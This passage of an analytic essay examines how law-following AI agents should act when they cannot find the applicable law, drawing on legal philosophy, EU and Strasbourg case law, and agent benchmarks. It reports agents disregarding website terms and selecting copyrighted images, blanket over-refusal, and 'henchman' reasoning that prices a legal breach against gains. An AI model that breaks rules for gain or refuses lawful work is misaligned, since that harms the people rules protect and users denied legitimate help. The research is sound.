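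Looking up the rules helped little. When the prompt included links to them, the agent built on GPT-5.2 opened the terms of 83 percent of the prohibited sites and the file for automated visitors at all of them, but held back at only 14 percent of the sites. When the researchers pasted the same rules into the prompt, it held back at 74 percent. In about 70 percent of the violations for which an agent gave a reason, it had read the file, found no restriction there and disregarded the terms of service. An agent that stops at the first permissive document would make the same mistake if a national statute allowed street markets but a by-law restricted them.

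Refusing to scrape is useful only on sites that prohibit it. The refusal rate on those sites minus the rate on sites that allow scraping shows how well the agent tells the two apart.

| Who decided, and what the prompt added | Refused where prohibited | Refused where not prohibited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to comply with the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, given the text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 points |
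| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to comply with the rules | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 points |
| People, with the plain instruction | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 points |

Claude's 99.7 percent, apparently the best result, reflects a blanket refusal triggered by the instruction to ignore the rules. Both models distinguished well between the sites only when they were given the text. The people were cautious but did not distinguish much between the sites, and even a strong legal warning widened the gap in how they treated them to only about 19 points.

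Scraping one public page is a minor breach of terms that may not bind the visitor, so these agents might follow criminal law more reliably. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But the by-laws on stalls are minor rules too, and these agents had a much easier job than the market organiser's agent would, because each website's rules were a click away.

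## What courts and legal philosophers say about law that cannot be found

Suppose the organiser's agent never finds the town's by-laws, books the square and leaves two metres between the stalls when the binder requires three. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on whether a rule that no search could find still counts as law. If it does, a court may still have to decide whether to excuse someone who didn't know about it. Lawyers keep the two issues apart because an organiser who is excused escapes punishment but still has to move the stalls, whereas he may space them as he likes if the by-law has no legal force.

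### King Rex's secret code

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a ruler who keeps rules from the public can fail to make law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a well-meaning King Rex who repeals every law in his kingdom and starts again. Rex can't write general rules, so he decides each dispute as it comes, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code and promises to follow it, but keeps its contents secret. His subjects resent this because, as INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller* explains, they want to know in advance what is illegal so that they can avoid it. Rex's later attempts also fail, including one code that nobody can understand and another that changes too often for anyone to keep up.

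Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures, including that rulers must publish their rules. He called the requirements the "inner morality" of law (Pomona College, *Fuller on Law and Morality*, 2022). He wrote that a total failure to meet any one of them results in something "not properly called a legal system at all".

That claim is about whole legal systems, and a town with one binder is not in Rex's position. Fuller didn't expect most citizens to read the law. He thought publication worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred looked anything up, because the others often copy people who know the rules, and because the public can't criticise secret rules or catch officials who ignore them. An AI agent that thousands of people consult would be one of the readers whom others copy, so if it can't read a by-law, it may mislead many people besides its own user.

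In a 1958 article, Fuller was harsher about individual secret statutes, calling them the worst kind of legal monstrosity. He asked whether German courts after the war should have searched Hitler's files for unpublished laws to determine citizens' rights.

### Hart and Raz on unpublished law

Fuller wrote that article in reply to the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a legal positivist. Positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as who made it and how, not on its merits. In Hart's theory, the officials of each legal system share a "rule of recognition", a set of tests for what counts as law. In Pomona College's example, a bill is law if majorities in Congress pass it and the president signs it, a test that does not require publication.

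Hart concluded in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a law can be complete before anyone tells the public about it, and even if nobody ever does, unless the system has a rule to the contrary. In the chapter *The Variety of Laws*, he asks whether an Act would fail to be law because the politicians who voted for it didn't know what it meant, as must happen with many sections of British tax law. He plainly thought it would still be law.

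This raises the problem of where the tests come from. The legal philosopher John Gardner describes a regress in which each law-maker needs authority from an earlier law, whose maker also needed authority, and so on up to the constitution and apparently beyond it. Hart answered that the chain ends in the practice of judges and other officials, who use the same tests. An agent may therefore have trouble even learning whether a country requires publication, since the answer could be in its constitution, in a statute, or only in what its judges do.

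Joseph Raz argued in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that open and clear rules make law better at its job, as sharpness does for a knife, but that law without them can still be law, just as a blunt knife is still a knife. On this view, an unpublished statute can be a valid law that does its job badly. But Raz also held that law must be capable of guiding people's behaviour, however inefficiently, and a system made up entirely of secret rules could hardly do that.

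Raz and Fuller hold similar views on King Rex. They differ more on whether publication is a moral matter. Hart thought it was mainly a matter of effectiveness, and joked that poisoners also have principles for doing their work well. These views don't settle the status of a single by-law kept in one binder, because Fuller's test is too coarse and Hart's depends on the country's own rules about publication.

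### An unpublished annex and a late translation

EU law has such a rule. The EU's treaties require it to publish regulations in its gazette, the *Official Journal*, and its Court of Justice has enforced this strictly.

In September 2005, security staff ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane in Vienna because he had tennis racquets in his hand luggage. A published EU regulation from 2002 listed banned items in general terms, including baseball bats "or similar instruments". The European Commission put more detailed rules in an annex to a second regulation but never published the annex, although it had written that passengers needed clear information about banned items. Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the court on the case, called this a defective publication, according to *Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston*.

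The court's summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-345/06* (2009), explains that the annex had no binding force where it tried to impose obligations on individuals. A rule can be enforced against people only if proper publication gave them the chance to learn of it. Because the annex was secret, the judges could not say in their ruling whether it covered tennis racquets.

The Court of Justice's *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007) is a harder case for law-following AI because the text was online. Skoma-Lux, a Czech wine importer, had allegedly misdescribed a red wine to customs on seven dates between March and May 2004. The Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May. The customs office fined the company, relying partly on an EU regulation that the EU did not publish in Czech in the *Official Journal* until 27 August. But a Czech version had been on the EU's legal website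 since November 2003.

The court held that the regulation could not impose obligations on Czech individuals or companies, even those that had read it or could have read it, because no EU rule at the time made website publication official. It relied on legal certainty and on equal treatment, since traders in older member states could consult an official text in their own language. Several governments had argued that knowledge of the regulation or access to it should count. Poland argued that a company should escape the regulation only if it had not learned of its contents some other way, and Estonia argued that a firm trading across borders every day could be expected to look online.

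The regulation was still valid. It applied in countries where the EU had published it properly, and it bound the Czech state. A customs officer's AI agent could therefore have retrieved an accurate, current, machine-readable rule and still been wrong to fine someone under it. The electronic edition of the *Official Journal* has been the authentic one since July 2013, which removes this problem there, but the problem remains wherever a government posts a text online before publishing it officially.

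### What "adequately accessible" requires

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, has been more flexible. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict certain freedoms only as "prescribed by law", so the court has had to decide what counts as law.

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on whether people can find the law is *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. English courts stopped the article because it might have been a contempt of court while families were suing the company that had sold the drug. Judges, not Parliament, had made the law of contempt.

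In Sunday Times v United Kingdom (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that unwritten law can count as law if it is "adequately accessible", meaning that citizens have an adequate indication of which rules apply to them. It must also be precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. The newspaper objected that Britain's highest court had relied on a new principle when it banned an article. The European Court cited an 1889 judgment, a legal encyclopedia and a warning from the newspaper's own lawyers, and concluded that the editor could have foreseen the risk. The newspaper still won, because the court found the ban unnecessary. By this standard, law is accessible if a lawyer could have found it in a good law library.

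Rules that officials do not publish fail the test. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a case about the censorship of prisoners' letters, the published prison rules were accessible but the unpublished orders and instructions to staff were not.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) falls in between. A Russian ministry had ordered phone companies to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. It printed the technical addendums only in a subscription magazine for communications specialists, though a private website had copied them. Russia's Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 2000 because it thought technical rules needed no general publication. The European Court of Human Rights did not consider the rules merely technical, since they affected everyone's privacy, and called the lack of a generally accessible official publication "regrettable".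 But it took the magazine and the website into account and did not pursue the point. It ruled against Russia on other grounds.

An unofficial website therefore helped the Russian government in Strasbourg, while an official one had not helped Czech customs in Luxembourg. The Strasbourg court asks whether people had a fair chance to learn the rule, whereas the Luxembourg court asked whether the EU had taken the steps its own law required. An agent that has found a text online has good evidence on the first question but may have none on the second.

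Even criminal law doesn't always have to appear in an official gazette. A European Court of Human Rights guide to the case law explains that "accessible" means "made public", but it also cites *Kononov v. Latvia* (2010), in which the court upheld a partisan commander's conviction for war crimes committed in 1944. The conviction rested on laws and customs of war that had not appeared in any official publication.

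### When a printed notice is enough

In many legal systems, a notice published on paper binds everyone, even people who have never seen it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho insured their wheat after a local committee acting for a government insurer told them that the whole crop qualified. Most of it didn't, because a regulation in the *Federal Register*, the US government's gazette, excluded wheat sown on land where winter wheat had failed. Drought destroyed the crop, and the insurer refused to pay.

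The US Supreme Court ruled for the insurer by five votes to four. Congress had provided that publication in the *Federal Register* gives everyone legal notice, so the farmers' ignorance made no difference. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the *Register*, and said that one who did would have no time to plant crops. The *Register* existed only on paper then, but the majority's reasoning didn't depend on how easily a farmer in Idaho could get a copy.

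A binder can also be enough. Under the ordinary procedure in England's Local Government Act 1972, a council must keep a printed copy of its confirmed by-laws at its offices, where anyone may read it free at reasonable hours. If the market town were in England, its binder would be roughly what that procedure requires.

The same is true of court decisions under the European Convention, which requires courts to pronounce their judgments publicly. *Report on the Accessibility to Judicial Decisions through Publication Standards* (Ondřejová, Callender Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1983 Italian case in which a court met this requirement without reading its judgment aloud, because it had deposited the judgment in a registry where anyone could get a copy. In a later Austrian case, the court did not meet the requirement, because it had held no public hearing and had opened the file only to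 people with a legal interest in it.

Under British law, some rules have force before anyone prints them. In *R v Sheer Metalcraft* (1954), a company was accused of charging more for steel than a government order allowed. The government had not printed the schedules of maximum prices with the order. A judge held that the order was valid once the minister had made it and laid it before Parliament. The company would have had a statutory defence if the government had not taken reasonable steps to inform those affected, but the government had done so. The unprinted schedules therefore gave the company only a possible defence, whereas in EU law an unpublished schedule made the rule unenforceable against Heinrich.

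### Why ignorance is usually no excuse

Courts have several reasons for punishing people who didn't know the law. One is that judges can rarely tell who was truly ignorant. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, argued in 1881 that excusing ignorance would also encourage it, because people would be better off not learning the law.

The results can be harsh, as examples in *The Right of Public Access to Legal Information* (Mitee, 2017) show. In *Rex v Bailey* (1800), English judges held a sailor guilty under a new Act that he had no way of hearing about at sea, though they recommended a pardon. In 1970 an American court applied an amendment to a crime committed about six hours after the amendment became law.

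Most systems therefore allow exceptions. The Model Penal Code, a template for American states, has a defence for people who did not know of a law that the authorities had neither published nor made reasonably available. German law excuses a mistake about the law if the person could not have avoided it. South African law goes further. In *S v De Blom* (1977), the country's highest court at the time cleared a woman of taking her jewellery abroad without permission because she hadn't known she needed permission. The court added that people who work in a regulated field may have to find out its rules, and failing to do so can be enough to convict them of offences that require only negligence.

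The best-known American exception also concerns a local rule. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone convicted of a serious crime to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years without registering. The trial court refused to hear her evidence that she didn't know she had to register, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

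In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse Lambert's conviction for failing to register under a city ordinance. The majority accepted that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse. But Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive", since she had only stayed in the city, and nothing about her situation would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register. The majority held that the state could not convict her without showing that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. It compared the ordinance to a law in print too fine to read.

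The ordinance was public, and the ruling left it enforceable against people who knew about it. The exception is also narrow. The majority distinguished Lambert's case from registration laws that resemble business licensing, which would include most rules for street traders. Justice Frankfurter, who had written the majority opinion in the Idaho wheat case, predicted in dissent that the ruling would become "a derelict on the waters of the law". *Lambert Revisited*, a law review article published 57 years later, also denies that the case established a general constitutional right to warning signs, because that would extend the Constitution too far into ordinary criminal law.

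### A proposed right of access to law

Mitee wants to replace these scattered exceptions with a general principle that "ignorance of inaccessible law is an excuse". He also proposes a UN convention requiring every government to put its full, current law online, free of charge and copyright. In support, Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann argue that if citizens can't plead ignorance, the state must give them a practical way to know the law, and that taxpayers have already paid politicians and officials to write it.

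The duty to publish is easier to defend than the excuse. An employer could plead ignorance of a minimum wage that existed only on paper, and workers would lose wages because the government had failed to publish it. Mitee limits the excuse to "appropriate circumstances", which leaves judges to decide how inaccessible a law has to be before the excuse applies. He is also optimistic in thinking that governments could digitise their law in a couple of years, since New Zealand has already spent ten years on its secondary legislation.

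### Whether the excuse carries over to AI agents

Courts don't punish AI agents, so for now the person who used or deployed the agent is the one who needs the excuse. That person can usually go to the town hall and read the by-laws. A judge deciding whether the organiser could have found them is unlikely to care that his software couldn't, just as it would be unlikely to matter that he had relied on an assistant who didn't go there.

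The issue is more complicated if the law gives agents duties of their own, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. An agent can read all of a country's statutes faster than a person can read one, so it has less excuse than a person for missing a rule that is online. It is at a disadvantage when a rule exists only on paper, but it can email the clerk, telephone the town hall or ask its user to go there, so it can usually still find the rule, though more slowly.

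Lambert escaped conviction partly because nothing prompted her to ask about the law. An AI agent that has read the national statute has reason to check for local by-laws, because the statute lets towns regulate markets. It has even more reason if it has found by-laws in neighbouring towns. A more capable agent will detect more of these signs, so its failure to check is harder to excuse. But if the law excused cruder models because they missed the signs, it would perversely reward developers for building them.

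Holmes's argument about incentives also applies more strongly to developers than to individuals, because a person's ignorance of a rule is usually accidental, while an agent's may result from what its developer chose to pay for. Suppose sending someone to copy a town's by-laws costs $40, so covering 500 towns costs $20,000. If courts excused every breach of a rule that wasn't online, the developer could save that money, and every organiser who used the agent in those towns might get the spacing wrong.

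The excuse does apply to AI agents when nobody could have found the rule. Neither a lawyer nor an AI agent could have read the Commission's unpublished annex, and neither would have been to blame. But an excuse only helps after the rule has been broken. An agent that suspects a by-law exists, and proceeds in the hope that a court will forgive its ignorance, is no longer ignorant in the way Lambert was.

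### Unpublished, on paper, or hard to find

These cases show that "the agent couldn't find it" covers three legal situations.

| State of the rule | Does it have legal force? | Is ignorance an excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities never published it | Not against individuals in EU law; sometimes in Britain | Often, where the rule has force at all |
| They published it only on paper | Yes, if the system accepts paper | Rarely |
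| It is online but hard to find | Yes, if it is officially in force | Almost never |

Of the rules in the table, only unpublished ones plausibly lack legal force, and only in some legal systems. The table covers enacted rules, so it leaves out unwritten custom, which courts can enforce even though it has no text to publish. Technical standards that governments make binding but publishers still sell don't fit neatly into any row.

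A rule can stay in force even when the whole legal profession overlooks it. In *R v Chambers* (2008), the English Court of Appeal was about to decide a tobacco smuggling case when someone noticed that the regulation everyone was relying on was no longer in force. According to Mitee, courts had applied it for seven years after its repeal, and prosecutors had to review the cases of more than 2,615 defendants. Nobody suggested that the newer regulation lacked force because the judges had missed it.

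Whether a law has been published depends on the official channel, not on whether a search engine can find it. The Czech customs text was online but legally unpublished, and by-laws kept in an English council's binder can be properly published even if they aren't online. In South Africa, by-laws have to appear in the provincial gazette, so an agent with every issue could show that an unpublished by-law was unenforceable. If one issue were missing, the agent couldn't tell whether a by-law it failed to find had been printed in that issue or never published.

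## What a law-following agent should do when it cannot find the law

O'Keefe and colleagues write that a law-following agent "refrains from taking actions that it believes would violate" a law it has to follow. Taken literally, this definition is too lenient on the market organiser's agent. The agent searched for the town's by-laws and found nothing, so it doesn't believe that leaving two metres between the stalls is illegal, and it satisfies the definition even if a by-law in the binder forbids that spacing. An agent that never searched would satisfy it too. A developer could even make an agent more law-following, in this sense, by removing its legal search tool.

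They probably don't intend this. Elsewhere in the article, the agent has to determine whether an action runs "an undue risk of violating the law", which it can't do without looking for the law. They also want a way to tell a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalisation, but leave open what such an effort involves.

One alternative is to ignore the agent's beliefs and judge only what it did. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents' actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agents' legal status. This is the right test for deciding whether the stalls have to move, but it is less useful for designing an agent, because it treats an agent that called the town hall and got a wrong answer the same as one that didn't call.

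Another option is to let the agent act only if it believes the action is lawful. This is too strict, because in most legal systems people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and they don't check for a law against sending an email before they send one. Under this rule, an agent could do almost nothing in a country with few laws online.

### What a failed search is worth

It is more promising to have the agent estimate the chance that its plan is illegal. Call *q* the chance, before any search, that the town has a rule against the plan, and *d* the chance that a search would find such a rule if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the rule exists anyway is

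*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*).

Say *q* is 0.5, because the national statute lets towns regulate markets and about half of them do. If a search would find 95 percent of such rules, a failed search lowers the chance that the town has one to about 5 percent. If it would find only 10 percent, a failed search lowers the chance only to 47 percent.

The agent can estimate *d* by searching for documents it knows exist. If council minutes mention 20 by-laws but the town's website has only two of them, a search of the site would probably miss a rule on stalls.

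### A duty to inquire

An agent that sees a 47 percent chance that its plan is illegal doesn't believe that the plan is illegal, but it clearly shouldn't go ahead yet. A duty to inquire would cover this case by requiring the agent to make a reasonable effort to find the law before acting.

The law imposes similar duties on people. If someone suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids opening it, American courts treat them as if they knew. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal for clarification. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which described lawlessness as acting "without reasonable regard to legal duties". An agent could act this way without believing that it was doing anything illegal.

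It is harder to settle how much effort an agent should reasonably make to find the law. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, reasonableness is an attractive standard for AI agents because so much of the law already uses it. Researchers can test how closely a model's judgments of what is reasonable match people's. But Lawfare also notes that models reflect the views of most populations imperfectly, and that probably includes the residents of a small town that keeps its laws in a paper binder.

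Developers could base how hard the agent looks for a law on its estimates of how likely a rule is to exist, how much harm a breach would do, and how much effort the next step would take. Searching official websites takes almost no effort, so the agent should always do it. It should email the town clerk if it sees signs of a local rule. Sending the user to the town hall makes sense for a market with forty stalls, but hardly for a child's lemonade stand. The agent should also record where it searched, whom it asked and what they replied, so that others can tell whether it really looked or made up an excuse later.

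Agents often skip even the easiest check. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents built on 11 models by having them choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and pitch decks. Half of the available pictures were in the public domain and half were copyrighted. The two kinds looked alike, and only the metadata showed which was which. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the agents chose a copyrighted picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs. Random choice would give about 50 percent.

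The researchers examined 100 of these violations from across the experiment. In about 45, the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25 others, it had read the copyright notice but chosen the picture anyway, sometimes assuming that the user already had the rights to everything in the project folder.

A reminder to respect intellectual property cut the AI systems' violation rate to between 10 and 25 percent. People who got the same reminder had lower rates, between zero and 7 percent. Developers could add a similar reminder to an agent's standing instructions with almost no effort.

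But inquiry doesn't help if the agent ignores what it finds, as the website-scraping agents often did. Reading the rules had only a modest effect even on the people Imperial and colleagues tested. On sites that prohibited scraping, those who read the terms refrained 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who didn't.

### Seven fallback rules

Suppose the agent has searched properly and still hasn't found the text of the law. It knows that three neighbouring towns require gaps of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 metres between stalls. The binder, which it can't see, requires 3 metres.

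| Fallback rule | What the agent does about the gap |
|---|---|
| Predict the local court | Leaves about 2.5 metres, its best guess at what a judge would enforce |
| Borrow foreign law | Uses the figure from another country whose rules it can read |
| Decide as a legislator would | Works out how much room a fire engine needs |
| Obey a core of shared prohibitions | Leaves whatever gap the organiser likes |
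| Apply the strictest plausible rule | Leaves 3.5 metres |
| Ask a local lawyer or official | Leaves 3 metres, if the answer is right |
| Refuse | Doesn't book the market |

An agent that cannot find the law could predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". Courts have the authority to settle disputes, and prediction ties the agent's judgment to theirs. The article compares this to the "Erie guess", named after a 1938 US Supreme Court case. When a federal court must apply a state's law and the state's decisions are inconclusive, it estimates how the state's highest court would rule.

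When an agent cannot find the law, its guess has to be about what the law requires. A federal judge guessing at state law may not reason that a state judge takes bribes, and an agent may not count on hiding evidence or getting a pardon. It also should not count on nobody going to court, because an AI henchman would make the same calculation about its chance of being caught.

An agent that cannot read the binder is in a different position from a federal judge making an Erie guess, who can read the state's statutes and is unsure only how the state's highest court would interpret them. A judge hearing a case about the market would send for the binder and read "three metres", so to predict the ruling the agent would have to guess what the binder says. Prediction is more useful when the agent has the text but its meaning is unclear, although selective publication can mislead the agent even then.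 Most American states also let a federal court put the question to the state's highest court instead of guessing, and the equivalent for an agent is to telephone the clerk.

Many agents may also use the same model and so make the same wrong guess about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a related problem, that one judge's ruling might change the conduct of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges. Panels work for rulings, but nobody reviews an agent's guess about an unpublished by-law until someone complains.

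An agent that cannot find the local law can borrow from a closely related legal system, as judges sometimes do. Botswana, Lesotho and Eswatini share much of their common law with South Africa, and their courts often follow South African decisions without being bound by them. An agent that has to decide whether a shopkeeper in Eswatini was negligent could reasonably consult South African cases.

Borrowing another country's law works for broad principles but not for local choices, since an agent can't infer what this town's council chose from another country's figure for the gap. Agents would also tend to borrow from the countries that publish the most, so places without databases would get the law of richer ones. Chatbots already do something like this by accident when they apply American rules to questions in English. An agent that borrows on purpose should at least tell its user which country's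 law it is using.

Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, requires judges to apply the rule they would make as legislators when neither statute nor custom covers a case. In doing so, they must follow established scholarship and case law. An agent could do the same for something new, such as drones delivering food to the stalls, if no town had yet made a rule about it.

Swiss judges use this power only when the law has a gap. Here the council has already made a rule that the agent cannot find, so an agent that writes its own rule, even a sensible one, unknowingly overrides elected officials. Kolt and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems shape the law that governs them. That process would be well under way if one popular model invented by-laws for every town that keeps its real ones in a binder.

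**Obeying a core set of prohibitions.** An agent can refuse to kill, steal, defraud or extort wherever it operates. It needs no database to follow these prohibitions, and they rule out the worst things it might do. The core could also include international human rights, which Kolt and colleagues mention as a possible check on unjust national laws. But it doesn't cover licences, food hygiene or the spacing of stalls, and even criminal law differs somewhat between countries. Insulting the head of state, for example, is a crime in only some of them. The core works best as a minimum, alongside whichever other rule the agent uses.

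**Applying the strictest plausible rule** gives 3.5 metres in the example, which satisfies the by-law in the binder. How often this would work depends on how many other towns the agent can check. If towns choose their figures independently and in the same way, with no ties, each of *n* + 1 towns is equally likely to have the strictest rule. The approach then fails when the missing by-law is stricter than all *n* known ones, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), or 25 percent with three neighbours and 5 percent with nineteen.

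Following the strictest plausible rule works when requirements differ only in degree and extra caution does little harm. A market organiser who leaves an extra half metre of space might lose one stall. The approach fails when requirements conflict, as when one country makes firms keep customer records for ten years and another makes them delete the records after five. It would also stop the organiser from holding the market at all if one neighbouring town bans street markets.

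Lawfare describes a worry that automated enforcement will give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. An agent that obeyed every old by-law it found would likewise restrict its own user in ways legislators never intended.

**Asking the clerk** is the only one of the seven rules likely to get the right number from the law itself, because the clerk can look it up in the binder. But the clerk may be away or mistaken, and the clerk's answer may not bind the authority, as the wheat farmers in Idaho discovered. A popular agent could also overwhelm a small office. Answering forty agents a day, at ten minutes each, would take the clerk nearly seven hours.

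Developers can avoid this by having the first agent ask for a photograph of the page and store it with the date for other agents to use. If enough agents did this, they would gradually put the binder online, though someone would still have to check for amendments.

**Refusing.** An agent that refuses doesn't break the by-law. But if it refuses plans that each have a 20 percent chance of being illegal, about four out of five refusals will block a lawful plan. Refusing can also be illegal. An agent that runs a payroll and stops because it can't find the rule on holiday pay may leave the staff unpaid and put the employer in breach.

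A better form of refusal is to hand the decision to a person. Lawfare discusses "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits a system's role in favour of human judgment, for instance when the system is too uncertain. The market agent could draft the booking, list the stallholders and tell the organiser which page of the binder it needs before it can confirm the date.

These approaches can be combined. The core should always apply. For everything else, the agent should ask if it can. While it waits for an answer, it should follow the strictest rule that might apply, if the possible rules differ only in degree and the extra caution has little downside. It should predict how courts would rule mainly when it has the text of the law, and otherwise hand over the decision.

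### What asking is worth

We can calculate whether asking is worth its cost. Suppose going ahead with the market is worth 100 to the organiser, the plan has a 0.2 chance of being illegal, a breach costs 1,000, and a reliable inquiry costs 20. If the inquiry shows that the plan is illegal, the agent drops it.

| Choice | Calculation | Breach costs 1,000 | Breach costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 − 0.2 × cost of breach | −100 | 60 |
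| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act if legal | 0.8 × 100 − 20 | 60 | 60 |

With the higher cost, asking is clearly best. With the lower one, asking and acting tie. In general, if *V* is the value of acting, *p* the chance of illegality, *L* the cost of a breach and *c* the cost of asking, asking beats acting when

*p*(*L* − *V*) > *c*,

and it beats refusing when (1 − *p*)*V* > *c*. Here the second condition holds for any inquiry that costs less than 80, so an agent that refuses without asking usually gives up too early.

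Asking can be worthwhile even if the clerk sometimes makes mistakes. If a breach costs 1,000 and the clerk overlooks one prohibition in ten, the agent will go ahead illegally 2 percent of the time and lose 900 each time. This lowers the value of asking from 60 to 42. If ten organisers share the answer, each pays 2 for the inquiry.

### The objection to pricing a breach

This calculation treats breaking the law as a cost to weigh against the gains, which is how an AI henchman reasons. If a breach cost 150, acting would be worth 70 and asking 60, so the agent would run a one-in-five risk of breaking the law to save the cost of a phone call. If the market were worth 10,000 and a breach still cost 1,000, the agent would go ahead even if it were certain that the plan was illegal.

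Counting the harm to other people as well as the fine makes the calculation easier to defend, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a big enough benefit to the user still outweighs any fixed harm.

The alternative is a fixed limit on the probability of illegality. Under a limit of 5 percent, the agent may not act while the chance of illegality is 20 percent, whatever the market is worth. It can ask, and act if the answer brings the chance below the limit. Kolt and colleagues list "probabilistic specifications" and formal guarantees among the options for how much assurance of compliance to require, but nobody can formally guarantee compliance with a page that the agent has not read.

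A fixed limit has problems of its own. One limit can't suit every law, because a 4 percent chance of putting a stall too close to its neighbour is tolerable but a 4 percent chance of killing someone is not. Small risks also add up. An agent that does twenty independent tasks, each with a 4 percent chance of being illegal, has a 56 percent chance of breaking the law at least once. And an agent under pressure to finish may persuade itself that a 6 percent risk is only 4 percent.

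Setting a lower limit for more serious laws deals with the first problem but also brings back prices in a cruder form. The difference is that legislators or regulators could set the limits in advance, and no user could get a higher limit by having more to gain. This design seems better. The agent can still use the calculation to decide whether to inquire further, but never to justify acting above the limit.

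The limit on an agent's risk of breaking the law shouldn't be zero. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should probably be able to take some actions that it predicts may be unlawful, because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply and because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. The second reason is weak for a by-law available only on paper. Someone who breaks a rule openly may get a court or council to reconsider it, but nobody learns anything from an agent that unknowingly breaks a rule.

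### Who bears the mistakes

Any such limit will affect places differently. With a *q* of 0.5, a failed search lowers the risk to 5 percent only if the search would find about 95 percent of the relevant rules. Searches of well-run databases might achieve that for national statutes, but they will not for a town that keeps its rules in a binder.

In each of two hypothetical towns, users give agents 100 tasks, 20 of which are illegal under local by-laws. One town publishes its by-laws online, and its agents read them correctly. The other keeps its by-laws in a paper binder, and its agents don't ask anyone about them.

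| Result | By-laws online | Binder, agents refuse | Binder, agents go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful tasks done | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Lawful tasks refused | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Illegal tasks done | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The town with the binder does worse whether the agents refuse or go ahead. Refusing hurts the traders and organisers who wanted to use the agents, while going ahead hurts the people the by-laws were protecting, such as a family whose street a fire engine can't enter.

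The same pattern would hold between countries. Those without a free legal database would lose much of the agent's usefulness if the developer made it refuse when it could not find the law, and would suffer from its legal mistakes if the developer let it go ahead.

Unequal refusals may themselves be illegal. Lawfare gives the example of an agent that learns to associate men with violent crime and refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. Where people live often correlates with their ethnicity and income, so an agent that refuses more often in certain districts could break laws against indirect discrimination, even if its developer meant it to consider only the state of the local database.

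When an agent refuses to act because it cannot find the law, the pressure falls on residents, who can't digitise a binder of laws themselves. Refusals might push governments to publish, but even a willing government can take years, as New Zealand's has.

Asking reduces both kinds of mistake, but it costs money that the other town doesn't have to spend. Developers could spread that cost over all their users. If 100 of every 10,000 tasks need an inquiry costing 20, the extra charge is 0.2 per task. Translation, customer support and servers already make agents more expensive to provide in some places, and few companies bill users there separately for them.

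### Agents that work for the state

An agent in the town's licensing office has less excuse for not finding the by-laws, because its employer owns the binder that contains them. The binder is just down the corridor, and the office only needs to scan it once. Such an agent's duty to inquire should require it to have the complete local rules before it decides anything.

A private person may do what the law doesn't forbid, but a public body generally needs a legal basis for what it does. An English judge drew this contrast in *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings*, a 1990s case about a council's ban on deer hunting. So a private organiser's agent may be free to go ahead when it finds no rule, but a council's agent should not fine a trader unless it finds a rule that allows the fine.

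A government agent may also have rules that the public can't see. Whether or not those rules bind anyone, a reasonable default is to let them restrict what the agent does to people but never expand it. The agent can follow a secret instruction to release a detainee sooner than the published policy requires. If a secret instruction is to detain nearly everyone, as the Home Office's was, the agent should stop and refer it to a lawyer outside the chain of command. Without a default like this, an official could get the agent to do anything by claiming that a confidential rule allowed it.

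Some secret rules lawfully expand the state's powers, for instance in intelligence work. A person with the authority to check such a rule would have to confirm it, which would slow the agent down. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that law-following requirements might delay governments in adopting AI, and regard this as perhaps the most significant objection to requiring proof of compliance before deployment.

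Predicting how courts would rule works badly for the executive branch because many of the rules that bind it are unlikely ever to come before a judge. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually interprets the law for the executive branch on the president's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that might refuse to follow such an interpretation. This question matters most for rules that neither the public nor the courts ever see, because the agent's refusal might be the only check.

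### Testing without an answer key

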